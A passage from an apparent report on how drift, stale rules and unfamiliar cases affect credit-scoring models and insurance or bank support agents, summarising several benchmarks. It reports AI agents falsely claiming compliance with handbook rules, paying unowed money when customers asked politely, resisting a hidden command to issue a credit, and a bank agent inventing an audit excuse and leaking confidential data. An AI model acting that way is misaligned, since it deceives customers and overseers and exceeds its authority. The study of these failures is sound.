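| 2018 | 25% | 0.759 | 1.958 | 4 of 4 |

LendingClub's borrowers had clearly changed, but the score PSI did not track their risk. It was lower in 2017 than in 2013, even though the default rate had risen from 16% to 27%. The study gives no accuracy figures for the frozen model, so the alarms can't be compared with any loss of accuracy. Shoeibi and colleagues tested their audit protocol on the same lender's loans. It reports ranking and calibration separately, which is more useful to a lender than a single severity score.

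The study then added artificial drift. When it added random noise to income, debt-to-income ratio and credit use, feature PSI rose by up to 1.84 and score PSI by up to 0.92 compared with the untouched data. When it also changed up to 20% of the default labels, every reading was identical to the one with noise alone. When it changed up to 25% of the labels and left the features untouched, no reading moved. The label changes could not affect the readings because none of the monitors uses outcomes. The result confirms that the software works as designed and illustrates how much concept drift such a dashboard can miss.

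The successes are less impressive than they look, because a lender has no untouched copy of its data to compare with. It would see only the total PSI, which was already far above the limit without the added noise. The noise changed the number of monitors in alarm in only one year, 2011.

Solozobov, who also wrote the LendingClub study, ran similar tests on 182 days of card payments from the IEEE-CIS data. The monitors detected altered features in all five 30-day windows, whether or not the labels were also changed. They missed label-only changes in every window, including the last, where relabelling had cut the fraud rate to 0.2% and the model's F1 to 0.008. The altered features produced a PSI of about 13 to 15, more than 50 times the alarm level, so the tests don't show how small a change the monitors could detect.

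The *Label-Free* study reports that feature PSI stayed below 0.07 on the untouched card data, and contrasts this stable period with LendingClub's changing one. But the detailed results in Solozobov's card study give feature PSI as a health score, which converts back to PSI values from 0.05 to 0.23. These are all below 0.25, so the contrast with LendingClub still holds, but the card data were less stable than the 0.07 figure suggests.

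### Alarms that stay on

From 2012, all four LendingClub monitors were in alarm every year, so they could not have signalled any further change. One monitor could have raised an alarm without any drift. It measured uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1 and had a limit of 0.5, but a model that correctly gave every borrower a 13% default risk would score 0.56. Staff who receive such alerts for years will probably stop investigating them. Comparing each year with the previous one would reset the monitors, but slow drift could then accumulate without setting off an alarm.

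Testing more features produces more false alarms. A firm that tests 376 features, as many as in Ozechi's data, at the 5% level should expect about 19 false alarms each time even if nothing has changed. Statistical corrections can reduce that number, but they don't stop the tests from flagging real changes that are too small to matter. With samples as large as Ozechi's, a gap of about 0.6 percentage points between the old and new cumulative distributions is statistically significant. Ozechi found significant shifts in 54% to 70% of the features, depending on the window, but the Random Forest's AUC did not fall significantly. The *Label-Free* study cites a similar experience with supply-chain models, where every KS test was highly significant but none of the shifts mattered in practice.

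Repeating a test raises the chance of a false alarm. A monthly check with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the months are independent. Solozobov explains that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance, so it isn't valid when a firm keeps testing until it finds apparent drift.

Some sequential tests avoid this problem by keeping a running score. Suppose a lender wants to know whether thin-file default risk has risen from 8% to 14%. It starts with a score of 1, then multiplies it by 0.14 / 0.08 = 1.75 each time a thin-file loan defaults and by 0.86 / 0.92 ≈ 0.93 each time one is repaid. If the risk is still 8%, the score stays at 1 on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the lender checks. If the risk has risen to 14%, the score will typically reach 20 after about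 150 loans. The LendingClub study used a similar score, which had reached 26.7 by 2018, but its formula was a rule of thumb and doesn't carry the 5% guarantee.

A firm can also try to raise alarms only for changes that hurt performance. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) trains a second model to estimate the main model's errors and monitors those estimates instead of every feature. This should prevent alarms for many harmless shifts. But the second model also learned from old outcomes, so its estimates can become inaccurate under concept drift too.

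### When the reasons change

Firms often have to explain why a model flagged a payment or refused a loan. SHAP, a common method for this, divides each prediction into contributions from the features. Monitoring these contributions can reveal that a model has begun to rely on different features, but an average over all cases can hide the change. Suppose the payment amount accounts for 20% of the explanation for an ordinary payment and 60% for a fraudulent one, and that 0.5% of payments are fraudulent. If the share for fraudulent payments falls to 30%, the average over all payments falls only from 20.2% to 20.05%.

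In *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, Wu (2026) found that a frozen model's feature importances changed more from month to month for frauds than for all payments. Wu trained the model on the first three months of simulated card payments, froze it and calculated the average importance of each feature in each following month. The distance between consecutive months' importance profiles, where 0 means identical, averaged 0.012 for all payments, 0.057 for frauds and 0.043 for the 1% of payments with the highest scores.

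Part of that gap may be noise, because each month had only 258 to 592 frauds, while the overall figure used a sample of up to 2,000 payments. When Wu varied that sample, the overall distance was 0.009 with 5,000 payments and 0.017 with 1,000. If the trend continued, 400 ordinary payments would give a distance of nearly 0.03, about half the figure for frauds. Wu calls the audit exploratory and gives no confidence intervals. Even so, an insurer or bank has good reason to track explanations for its highest-scoring cases separately, because its investigators see those cases. It can do this immediately, without waiting to learn which cases were fraudulent.

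Explanations can also become less faithful to the model. Ozechi tested this by replacing the five features that an explanation ranked highest with typical values and measuring how much the frozen detector's score changed. The change was 3.5% in the first window and 3.2% in the last, a relative fall of 9.1%. Replacing random features had much less effect, so the explanations were still far better than chance. When Ozechi retrained the detector but kept the old explanations, replacing their top-ranked features had only 72% to 77% of the effect of replacing those from new explanations. A firm that replaces its model should therefore generate new explanations.

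SHAP explanations also depend on the background sample against which contributions are commonly measured. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* warns that they can mislead when that sample no longer resembles current applicants. An income of $40,000 might count in a borrower's favour if the lender uses a 2015 sample with an average of $35,000, but count against the borrower if it uses a newer sample with an average of $45,000. The prediction would be the same in both cases, so a lender should record which sample it used before it compares explanations from different years.

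Monitoring a model's explanations doesn't reveal concept drift that leaves the features unchanged, because the same application always gets the same explanation if the model and the background sample stay fixed. If thin-file borrowers' true default rate rises from 8% to 14%, their explanations still accurately describe why the model predicted 8%.

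## What happens to an agent when the rules change and its weights do not?

An insurer can change an agent's behaviour by editing a document, without changing the agent's weights. But the edit helps only if it affects the agent's decisions, and the old rule can remain at several points between the document and a decision.

### One claims limit, followed through an agent

In the food-spoilage example, lowering the limit from AUD 500 to AUD 300 reduces the correct payment on an AUD 480 claim from AUD 430 to AUD 300.

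1. Staff change the limit in the claims manual. The old figure also appears in a quick-reference sheet, last year's training slides and a team chat, which nobody edits.
2. The agent doesn't open the manual itself. It uses a search index, or notes that someone compiled from the manual, and these keep the old limit until someone rebuilds them.
3. When a claim arrives, the agent searches for the spoilage limit. The passages with the old and new figures match the search about equally well.
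4. The model reads the results, together with any notes in its memory and whatever it learned about such limits in training.
5. It works out the payment and calls the payment tool.

The old limit can remain in place at any of the first four steps, and at the fifth the model can still fail to apply the new one. In each case the insurer sees the same AUD 430 payment and needs the agent's log to find the cause.

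### Why search can return the old version

Many retrieval systems rank passages by their similarity to the question. Murshed (2026) explains in *StaleBench* why similarity cannot identify the current version of a fact. If someone asks which team a player is on now, every stored version matches because they all name the player. Murshed used 892 facts that had changed over time to compare a memory that followed a retention policy with one that kept everything. Both returned the same statement first for every question, but when the statements had no dates, the accuracy of the answers differed by 29.5 points for one model and 65.6 for another. An insurer that checked only whether the top search result was current would miss this difference.

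Successive versions of a legal text are especially hard to tell apart, since they may differ by a single number. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) gives the example of Article 219 of the French tax code, which kept its article number while the standard corporate tax rate fell from 33⅓% in 2018 to 25% in 2022. On 209 questions about the law on a particular date, models that searched only the current code gave the right article and value 2.7% of the time, compared with 98.3% for models that searched all versions by date. The second result shows that models can apply an old version well once the search takes the date into account, though the first reveals little because the current text contained the right value for only one of the questions.

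The older version was the right one in those questions, and this can also happen in insurance. If the new limit applies only to food that spoils on or after 1 July, a customer who claims in July for food spoiled by a power cut in June should still get AUD 430. An insurer that had deleted the old wording would underpay that customer by AUD 130. Insurers should instead store each version with its dates and have the agent search by the date of the loss.

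Using the wrong version of a rule does little harm if only the wording has changed. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark on Thai law, includes 759 questions whose legal sections had been amended. Giving models the current text instead of the text in force at the time lowered their average score by 0.25 points on the benchmark's scale. The loss was 0.45 points on the 428 questions where the amendment changed the rule itself, which implies almost no loss on the rest. The models' citations hardly got worse even when the rule had changed, so checking that an agent cites the right clause is a poor test of whether it has the right version.

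### Old rules in the agent's memory

An agent's notes can remain in use after the record they came from has been replaced. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), an agent inherits a one-line note based on a record from day 31. A new record replaces that one on day 68, but nobody updates the note, and the agent must make a decision on day 79. The note's wording is the same as it would be if the record had not changed. The agent sees the new record only if it looks up the note's source, and it can do this for only a limited number of notes.

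Agents also fail to update their own notes. According to *Supersede* (2026), strong models use an updated value well when they can read it. But when limited memory forces them to choose what to keep, they discard or fail to overwrite values that matter later. Neither a larger model nor a larger memory closed the gap. Training a small model on the task nearly doubled its accuracy on new cases, but a firm that keeps its agent's weights frozen can't use that remedy. It can instead keep payment limits out of memory and make the agent look them up for every claim.

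### When training and the new rule disagree

It is hard to find a public test that sets a new lending or insurance rule against an older one the model learned in training. The closest substitutes are tests on tax law and other statutes, which change often.

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested two models on 115 questions about German laws, including tax law, that had changed after November 2024, by which time both models' training data had ended. In one question, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email, which became a valid way to object in January 2025. The table gives the share of answers that reached the right legal outcome.

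| Model | No documents | Web search | Law in force on the relevant date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |

The scores without documents overstate what the models knew, because many questions have a yes-or-no answer that a model can guess. The language model that graded these answers gave none of them full marks for legal reasoning. The prompt told the models to decline if they lacked information, but ChatGPT-5.1 never did, and Claude declined only 22 times. Both models are old now, but a newer model also doesn't know about laws passed after its own training. Supplying the right text corrected most of the wrong outcomes, so in this test the models could usually apply the new rule in place of the old one.

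A model answering without documents may also give an amount that was never the law. Nicolaysen (2026), in *Outdated numeric values from Norwegian statutes and regulations in a further-trained model*, asked two open models for amounts in Norwegian law. Each gave an outdated amount in 5.6% of its interpretable answers, but about nine in ten interpretable answers were wrong in some other way.

Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, tested the conflict more directly. They changed numbers in US tax statutes, put the altered text in the prompt and asked models whether statements about a taxpayer's bill were correct. In other versions, they changed the numbers in the taxpayer's case, or in both the case and the statutes.

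| System | Original | Statute changed | Case changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 85% | 85% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 81% | 82% | 84% |
| GPT-5 with a rule engine | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

GPT-5's 13-point drop is more likely to have happened because the model had seen some of the original test cases in training than because the old law in its weights was overriding the new text. Its accuracy fell just as much when only the case was changed and the statute was still the one it could have learned. GPT-4.1, which did not lose accuracy, belongs to the group of models that showed less sign of having memorised the test.

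In the last row, GPT-5 only translates the case into code, and a separate program applies hand-coded rules. That made the results steadier, but the program will apply the old rule every time until someone enters the new number.

Well-known rules may be harder to displace. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) examined cases in which a text contradicted a model's trained answer. Models followed the text less often when the fact was more popular, and so probably more common in their training data. A Llama model followed the text 85% of the time for the least certain facts, but 54% of the time for the most certain. A change to a national tax rate may therefore be riskier than a change to one insurer's spoilage limit, which the model has probably never seen.

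A model can also misapply a rule even when it has the text. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023) found that GPT-3 referred to the wrong parts of a tax statute even when the prompt included the statute. Agents in *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) found the company handbook, quoted it and often carried out the check it required, then acted against the result. An ordinary message from someone without the necessary authority could be enough to make an agent disregard the rule. In nearly every failed run, the agent confidently reported that it had complied, often citing the sections it had broken. An insurer therefore can't rely on the agent's report that it applied the new limit.

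### Six rounds of policy in Context2Agent Bench

Most of these tests isolate one step, but *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) tests the whole chain. A coding agent, called the builder, reads an invented company's documents and chats, then writes a customer-support agent. The company then changes its policies five times, and the builder updates the agent after each change, making six stages in all. At every stage the support agent talks to simulated customers and changes records in a ticketing system. A ticket passes only if all the final records and actions are right.

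| Setting | Documents | Tickets | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Inference, which runs AI models for businesses | 26, growing to 79 | 290 | Policies change, and the builder chooses the design |
| Skyway Air, an airline | 10,398, growing to 10,684 | 311 | Policies change, with six set designs |
| Knowledge Perturbations, based on Redwood | 22 to 60 | 67 | Documents are complete, fragmented, incomplete, conflicting or noisy |

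Agents from seven builder models handled the 668 tickets in 15,571 conversations. Every support agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose weights stayed fixed while the documents changed. But each builder tried to update its agent at every stage, so the benchmark measures how well updates work, not what happens without them.

The Skyway designs differ in what the agent can read. Two keep the original documents, which the agent either searches through an index or explores with read-only file commands. In the other four, the builder rewrites the documents as linked notes, a graph of facts, or prompts and workflows, and can overwrite a rule when it changes. The table gives the share of tickets that passed.

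| What the agent reads | New rule | Unchanged rule | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph of facts | 59% | 53% | 55% |
| Rewritten notes, file commands | 57% | 56% | 51% |
| Prompts and workflows | 57% | 54% | 51% |
| Rewritten notes, search index | 49% | 45% | 46% |
| Original documents, file commands | 56% | 52% | 45% |
| Original documents, search index | 47% | 41% | 34% |

Agents with the original documents had pass rates 11 to 13 points lower on changed-rule tickets than on new-rule tickets, while the other agents' rates were 3 to 7 points lower, allowing for rounding. Some of that difference may exist because new-rule tickets were easier, since they had the highest pass rate in every design. Compared with unchanged-rule tickets, agents with the original documents did 7 points worse on changed-rule tickets, and the other agents did between 2 points better and 5 points worse. Rewriting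 the documents still looks safer, but its advantage is smaller on this comparison.

Rewriting an agent's notes costs more at first, but agents with rewritten notes cost less than half as much per ticket to run, and the savings covered the extra building cost after about 80 tickets. The builder can also miss a change. In one Redwood update, the builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, selected documents by modification date and overlooked newly added files, and its agent's pass rate dropped sharply.

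### Old versions and missing clauses

A few old versions of a rule did little harm. On one Skyway hotel-refund ticket, agents that held three or four of them passed all 14 attempts. But when agents had every rule they needed for a ticket, their success rate fell from about seven in ten to one in three if they also held six or more old versions. It halved again when they also failed to get a decisive detail from the customer. Devanathan and colleagues did not assign old versions at random, so part of the fall may reflect harder tickets, such as those whose rules had changed most often.

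Agents sometimes failed after a rule change without applying the old rule. In one ticket, a passenger's vegetarian meal was missing and the flight landed more than four hours late. The airline owed a goodwill credit and compensation, and at the third stage the compensation rose from $150 to $175. On this ticket and one other that ran through all six stages, no agent paid the old $150 in 288 attempts after the change. One agent that searched the original documents looked for the update but paid $200, a figure from a decoy page in the benchmark.

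The pass rate for this ticket hardly depended on the change in compensation. Agents with rewritten material passed 44% of attempts before the change and 42% after it, while agents with the original documents passed 25% and 31%. The pass rate depended more on how well the builder had initially captured the rules. Runs that passed the ticket at the first stage passed 53% of later attempts, compared with 28% for runs that failed it.

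A firm may also withdraw a rule before agreeing on a replacement. When Devanathan and colleagues deleted decisive clauses from two Redwood rules, pass rates fell by a median of 15 points. Splitting rules across several pages did much less damage. Adding dated drafts or irrelevant documents to this small collection did not reduce accuracy.

One of the deleted clauses named the team that handles requests for audit logs, and the revised page listed the question as pending. The agent should have left the team field unchanged or referred the request to a person. It did so in only 8 of 70 attempts, and in 57 it chose the same team without a valid basis. The guess came from the seven builders, which had all written a team into the agent's instructions. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, had used a contact listed for a different purpose. Even the successful agents hadn't noticed the gap and had only put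 off choosing a team. An insurer that suspends a claims rule should therefore write an interim one, such as referring every affected claim to a person.

### Customers who ask politely

In all three settings, most failures happened even though the agent already had the rule it needed. The customer's manner also made a large difference. Devanathan and colleagues gave the simulated customers 14 kinds of behaviour. The agents resolved 66% of tickets from plain, cooperative customers and a smaller share for each of the other 13. They did worst with customers who gave a wrong detail and then corrected it, where their resolution rate was less than half the rate for plain customers. Each ticket was paired with only one kind of behaviour, so some of these differences may come from the tickets rather than the behaviour.

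Four airline tickets show when agents paid money that the company did not owe.

| What the customer did | Unowed payments |
|---|---|
| Hid a command to issue a $500 credit in a question about fees | 0 of 144 attempts |
| Asked the agent to skip the usual steps and compensate a cancellation announced five days ahead | 27 of 36 attempts |
| Asked for a family exception to get a refund on a sister's booking | 34 of 36 attempts |
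| Claimed for two passengers, then tried to explain that only one had flown | 125 of 141 recorded conversations |

Devanathan and colleagues report that about nine in ten agents gave in to polite requests, even when they had the rule. In the second and third rows together, the figure was 61 of 72, or 85%. GPT-5.6 Sol ignored the hidden command even when the builder had left out the rule against such tricks, but it needed safeguards from the builder to resist ordinary requests. The few agents that refused mostly had step-by-step eligibility checks. In the last row, most agents paid in their first reply, and the conversation usually ended before the customer could correct the number of passengers. Agents could avoid that error by confirming the details before paying.

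These mistakes occurred without any change in the rule, so they are not policy drift. But if more customers learn that a polite request works, a frozen agent will make more payments that aren't owed, even though its rules and weights stay the same.

How far these results apply to a bank or insurer is uncertain. The two companies were invented, and neither was a financial firm. GPT-5.6 Sol played both the customers and the support agents, and another runtime model might make different mistakes. Devanathan and colleagues ran each combination of builder and design only once, so small differences between designs could be chance. The drafts in the small collection were clearly dated or labelled, unlike many outdated files in a real company. The pass rates come from fixed checks of the records, but a language model judged which rules each agent held, so the figures on stale versions are less certain.

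### Why obedience can't fix a wrong rule

Suppose the insurer lowers its spoilage limit but doesn't tell the agent. Of the next 1,000 claims, 200 are for AUD 480, and applying the old limit overpays each of these by AUD 130. The change doesn't affect the other 800. The table compares an agent that follows its written rules 90% of the time with one that follows them 99% of the time.

| | Follows written rules 90% of the time | Follows written rules 99% of the time |
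|---|---|---|
| Unaffected claims paid correctly | 720 of 800 | 792 of 800 |
| Claims overpaid under the old limit | 180 of 200 | 198 of 200 |
| Cost of those overpayments | AUD 23,400 | AUD 25,740 |

The more obedient agent makes more of these overpayments, but its overall accuracy is better, so the insurer may think the upgrade worked.

Choi and colleagues studied this problem using tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service. They found three kinds of cases where the written policy and the benchmark's expected action disagreed.

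- **An ambiguous list.** The airline's written policy gives a full refund to insured customers who cancel for health or weather reasons. The required policy covers other legitimate unforeseen reasons too.
- **A missing exception.** The shop's written policy allows exchanges only for a different version of the same product. The required policy also lets a customer swap a broken item for an identical one.
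- **A false condition.** The airline's rule on compensation for delays, described earlier, is of this kind.

Choi and colleagues wrote three new versions of each affected task, one simpler, one more complex and one with a different customer, making 30 new tasks in total. They then compared ways of helping the agent learn the required policy. Their own method, PolicyBank, uses a second agent to review each finished task and the developer's feedback. The second agent then adds or revises an entry that states when an action applies, what to check and who is eligible. The table gives results for Gemini 3 Pro on the new airline tasks.

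| What the agent had | Average success | Success in all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy only | 1% | 0% |
| Memory of successful tasks (two methods) | 1–2% | 0% |
| Memory of lessons from successes and failures | 23% | 10% |
| PolicyBank, told only pass or fail | 31% | 0% |
| PolicyBank, with the expected action explained | 74% | 48% |
| A person's clarification of the policy | 90% | 87% |

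Memories of successful tasks didn't help, because they left out the failures that would have exposed the faulty rule. Pass-or-fail feedback helped a little, but didn't show the agent which clause was wrong. When the feedback included explanations, PolicyBank closed 82% of the gap between using the written policy alone and having a person clarify it ((74 − 1) / (90 − 1)).

The near-zero scores partly reflect how Choi and colleagues chose the tasks. They looked for policy gaps among tasks that four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, had consistently failed. Claude still succeeded on 30% of the new airline tasks with the written policy alone. On the retail tasks, Gemini succeeded 31% of the time and Claude 47%. The 30 tasks come from only ten originals, and each set came directly after its original, while the correction was recent. The policies were faulty from the start, so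 the experiment doesn't test how well PolicyBank handles a series of rule changes.

PolicyBank also depends on a person who knows what the firm wants. If a manager already knows that the spoilage limit is now 300, correcting the manual is simpler than using PolicyBank. The method is more useful when staff can see that a decision is wrong but don't know which clause caused it. But the agent may still learn too broad a lesson. After one correction about refunds, it began to allow some cancellations that the required policy still ruled out, and it needed a second correction. Each learned entry can also become outdated when the policy next changes.

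It isn't always clear whether the written rule or the expected answer is wrong. When the two disagreed in τ-bench, Choi and colleagues took the answer key as what the company really wanted, whereas other users of the benchmark had treated the same disagreements as errors in the key. Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine benchmarks in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* and found many faulty answer keys and scoring programs. In one tax benchmark, the program that produced the answers ignored an instruction to enter zero in place of a negative amount, and fixing it changed 27 of 300 answers. In another, the scoring program deleted decimal points, and fixing that raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models.

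An insurer faces the same uncertainty when a reviewer disagrees with the claims manual. If the manual is out of date, the agent should learn from the reviewer, but if the reviewer is still using the old limit, the agent will learn a rule that no longer applies. Someone with authority over the policy has to decide which is right before anyone corrects the agent.

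## Does an agent's conduct get worse with unfamiliar customers and cases?

An agent may have the current rules and still face claims and customers unlike any in the insurer's tests. Suppose the insurer owes a customer AUD 430 for spoiled food. If the agent misreads the invoice and pays AUD 300, it has made an ordinary error. If it pays AUD 430 on one run and refuses the identical file on the next, it is inconsistent. If it refuses the claim and cites an audit that doesn't exist, the invented reason is misconduct, whatever caused it. An accuracy score can't distinguish these kinds of failure, and evidence of one kind doesn't establish the others.

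### Company rules that differ from industry habit

*Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from 2025 as assistants to an underwriter at a fictional company that insures small businesses. The benchmark, UNDERWRITE, has 300 tasks, such as deciding whether to consider an applicant, which other products to offer and what policy limit to set. The agent has to find the company's rules in written guidelines and a database, and question a simulated underwriter who gives at most two facts at a time. Professional underwriters reviewed the tasks and the company's rules for realism.

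In one of the harder tasks, the agent must decide whether an applicant counts as a small business. The size limits are based on a 2012 list of industry codes, but the agent can look up only the 2022 codes directly. It has to use two more tables to convert the 2022 code to a 2012 code, then find out whether the limit applies to staff or revenue.

The share of correct answers ranged from 30% for the weakest models to about 90% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models also differed in how well they questioned the underwriter. Per conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro asked an average of 1.61 questions the underwriter could not answer, compared with 0.15 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

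Dsouza and colleagues also checked whether unexpected answers were harder to reach. They showed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each task with its correct answer but without the company's guidelines, and asked them to rate how surprising the answer was. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved nearly all of the least surprising tasks but only 66% of the most surprising ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 92% of the least surprising tasks and 88% of the most surprising.

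Unfamiliar rules therefore seem to hurt weaker models much more, but the ratings are a rough guide. The two models' ratings agreed only modestly (rank correlation 0.34). Surprising answers may also take more steps to find. The scale measures how unusual the company's answer is, not how unusual the customer is.

Some models named products that this insurer doesn't sell. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano did this 58% to 66% of the time in tasks about which other products to offer. All of these products were common in the industry, so the models had probably learned about them in training. The agents then asked the underwriter for details that mattered only for those products. These were ordinary errors, since nothing suggests that the agents were covering up a failure. An insurer that stops selling a common product should watch for the same mistake.

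To measure consistency, Dsouza and colleagues ran GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the tasks up to four times and counted a task as solved only if every run was correct. This lowered the scores by roughly 20%. An agent that gets 90% of single runs right would still solve 90% of tasks on all four runs if it always failed the same ones, but only 66% (0.9⁴) if every task had a 10% risk of failure on each run. A 20% fall would leave 72%, which is much closer to 66% than to 90%, so many of the failures must be on tasks that the agent solves on other runs.

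The agents received the same tasks each time, so this inconsistency would exist without any drift. It complicates monitoring, because a firm that reruns last year's cases will see some answers change even if the agent and its documents haven't changed.

### What happens when one fact changes

*InsClaimBench* tests whether a model changes its decision when a relevant fact changes and keeps it otherwise. It contains 3,780 claim files in 375 families, covering motor, property and health insurance. Each family has a base claim and about nine variants, each of which changes the facts behind one rule but keeps the rules and unrelated evidence the same. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the files, so they are probably tidier than real ones. Expert-defined formulas determine the correct answers.

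In the benchmark's worked example, the correct payment depends on whether the patient was treated for an accident or an illness. The patient submits a medical bill for 24,000 yuan. The policy doesn't cover 2,000 of this, and the patient has already received 10,000 in other compensation, which leaves 12,000 eligible. The policy pays half of the first 10,000 and all of the rest, for a total of 7,000. The treatment took place during the policy's waiting period, but the claim is still covered because the policy makes an exception for accidents. If the file described an illness instead, the exception would not apply and the correct payment would be zero.

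Six recent models decided correctly whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases, but got both the decision and the amount right in only 48% to 73%. Claims experts who reviewed about a tenth of the families made the right payment decision 97% of the time. The comparison favors the experts, who had the text of every rule, while the models had only the claim file. An agent that looked up the rules might do better.

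Small error rates add up over a whole claim. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 95.5% of individual rules correctly, but it got every rule right in only 37% of claims, which involve about 23 rules on average. If the errors were independent, the figure would be about 35% (0.955²³).

The paired files show what happened after one fact changed. The benchmark divides each decision into three parts: whether the contract and claimant are eligible, what happened and why, and whether the policy covers it.

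| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | Range for all six models |
|---|---|---|
| Judged a changed rule correctly in both files | 84% | 69–84% |
| Judged a changed part of the decision correctly in both files | 68% | 51–69% |
| Got a changed part wrong after judging the original correctly | 30% | 29–40% |
| Got the new amount wrong after judging the changed rules and the original amount correctly | 11% | 9–19% |

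When GPT-5.6 Sol failed on a changed part, it nearly always gave the same answer to both files, so it seems to have missed the relevance of the new fact. Its error rate after a change was 30%, about twice its 14% average across the three parts. The change itself may have added little difficulty, because the changes may have fallen more often on the question of what happened and why. That part was the hardest for every model, and GPT-5.6 Sol got it wrong in 27% of all cases.

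The models also changed answers that should have stayed the same. GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 10% of the parts whose correct answer had not changed. Some of these changes may come from inconsistency between runs, which an insurer could measure by submitting the same file twice.

Accuracy also depended on the type of claim. Kimi K2.6 made the right payment decision on 87% of motor claims but only 70% of medical claims. If an insurer's claims went from 80% motor and 20% medical to an equal split, this population shift alone would lower the model's overall accuracy from 83% to 78%.

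In 48% of claims, GPT-5.6 Sol made the right payment decision but misjudged at least one rule. An insurer that used those judgements in its letters could pay a customer correctly but give the wrong explanation. That would be an honest mistake, unlike an invented audit. The model judged rules and decided payments in separate requests, so the benchmark doesn't show that it relied on the mistaken judgements when deciding whether to pay.

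### The same claim from a different customer

A fair agent should give the same answer when only the customer's way of writing changes. *InsClaimBench* doesn't test this, because each variant changes a fact that matters to the claim. In UNDERWRITE, the agents talk to an underwriter, not to customers. Devanathan and colleagues found that support agents did best with plain, cooperative customers, but the study varied how customers behaved, not their dialect, language or social group. None of these results shows whether a lending or claims agent treats customers unequally on those grounds.

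An insurer could test this by adapting the method of paired files. It could take 1,000 finished claims and ask people who speak English as a second language to rewrite each customer's account in their own words. Reviewers would check that the facts hadn't changed. Suppose the agent pays 900 of the original claims and 870 of the rewritten ones, including 60 claims it pays only in the original version and 30 it pays only in the rewritten version. If the wording made no difference, those 90 disagreements should split about evenly. A split of 60 to 30 is 3.2 standard errors from even, which is strong evidence of unequal treatment.

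The insurer should also run the original files twice. If the agent is inconsistent, it might again give different answers on 90 claims, but neither run should be systematically more generous than the other. Consistently less generous decisions on the rewritten claims would therefore point to unequal treatment, while many disagreements without that pattern would point to inconsistency.

The comparison should cover more than payments, because an agent could pay both versions equally often but ask second-language customers for more documents, refer them to staff more often or give them vaguer reasons. The insurer should also count overpayments and underpayments separately, because two groups can have the same error rate even if the errors mostly favour customers in one group and the insurer in the other.

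### A bank agent that invented an audit

Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, studied what a customer-service agent does when its rules leave it no honest way to answer. The J.P. Morgan researchers ran simulated bank conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A second language model played a customer who kept asking for billing information. A controller blocked the agent from looking this up, and the researchers removed the agent's honest alternatives step by step. The table totals the results for the billing agent.

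| Conditions, each added to those above | Turns | Turns with an invented obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't look up the bill, and the prompt adds threats and hints | 360 | 0 |
| The agent may not share data it already has | 60 | 0 |
| The agent has no billing data and may not drop its role | 300 | 22 |
| The agent can't use company policy as an explanation | 30 | 4 |
| The agent may not retract earlier statements, and the prompt includes sample excuses | 300 | 100 |

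In the 360 turns when the agent still had honest ways out, it did not invent any obstacles, but it disclosed confidential data 62 times and dropped its assigned role 26 times, for example by saying that it was only an AI. A test for false statements alone would not have detected the disclosures.

Once the agent had no billing data and could not drop its role, it told one customer that an "audit restriction" was blocking the account details. Seven turns later, it blamed a delayed hand-off between two computer systems. Its prompt included only that the customer's record was loading, and nothing about an audit or a hand-off.

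Rodríguez and colleagues then ran eight sessions of 60 turns each under two of the stricter conditions. The agent invented obstacles in six sessions, starting between turns 11 and 32. It invented them in 62 of 240 turns with a retired customer who held it to earlier promises, and in 23 of 240 with a software engineer who asked technical questions. The customers differed in both background and tactics, so the results don't show whether background affected how the agent treated them.

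Giving the agent the missing facts helped only early in the conversation. When the researchers supplied the correct balance at turn 5, before the agent had invented anything, it passed the figure on. At turn 10, after it had invented one obstacle, it acknowledged the figure but still claimed there was a system problem. At turns 15 and 20, it ignored the figure. Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that fabrication reinforces itself, because using the correct balance would expose the earlier falsehoods. But they tried each condition only once. The later attempts also came after longer conversations, which could explain part of the result.

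Some of the constraints are realistic. A bank may well give its agent a fixed role, restrict its access to accounts and discourage it from sending customers elsewhere. If the account system fails, the agent may have no permitted way to help. Policy drift can also make the constraints conflict. For example, a bank might close the telephone line that its agent used for referrals but keep an older instruction never to end a conversation without a solution. Each decision may have made sense at the time, but together they leave the agent without an acceptable answer when it can't solve the problem itself.

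Other constraints are much less realistic. Before the agent invented anything, the researchers had given it permission to offer plausible explanations and hinted at using excuses, and they kept those instructions as they added more. Rodríguez and colleagues call the inventions spontaneous, which is true of the audit but not of the idea of making an excuse. The hints alone were not enough, since the agent invented nothing while it had honest alternatives. But the experiment doesn't show how often the agent would invent excuses without the hints.

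The conversations were also longer and more hostile than most customer-service chats, and the tests covered only one model, which is now old. The results show that such misconduct is possible, but not how often it happens in real banks.

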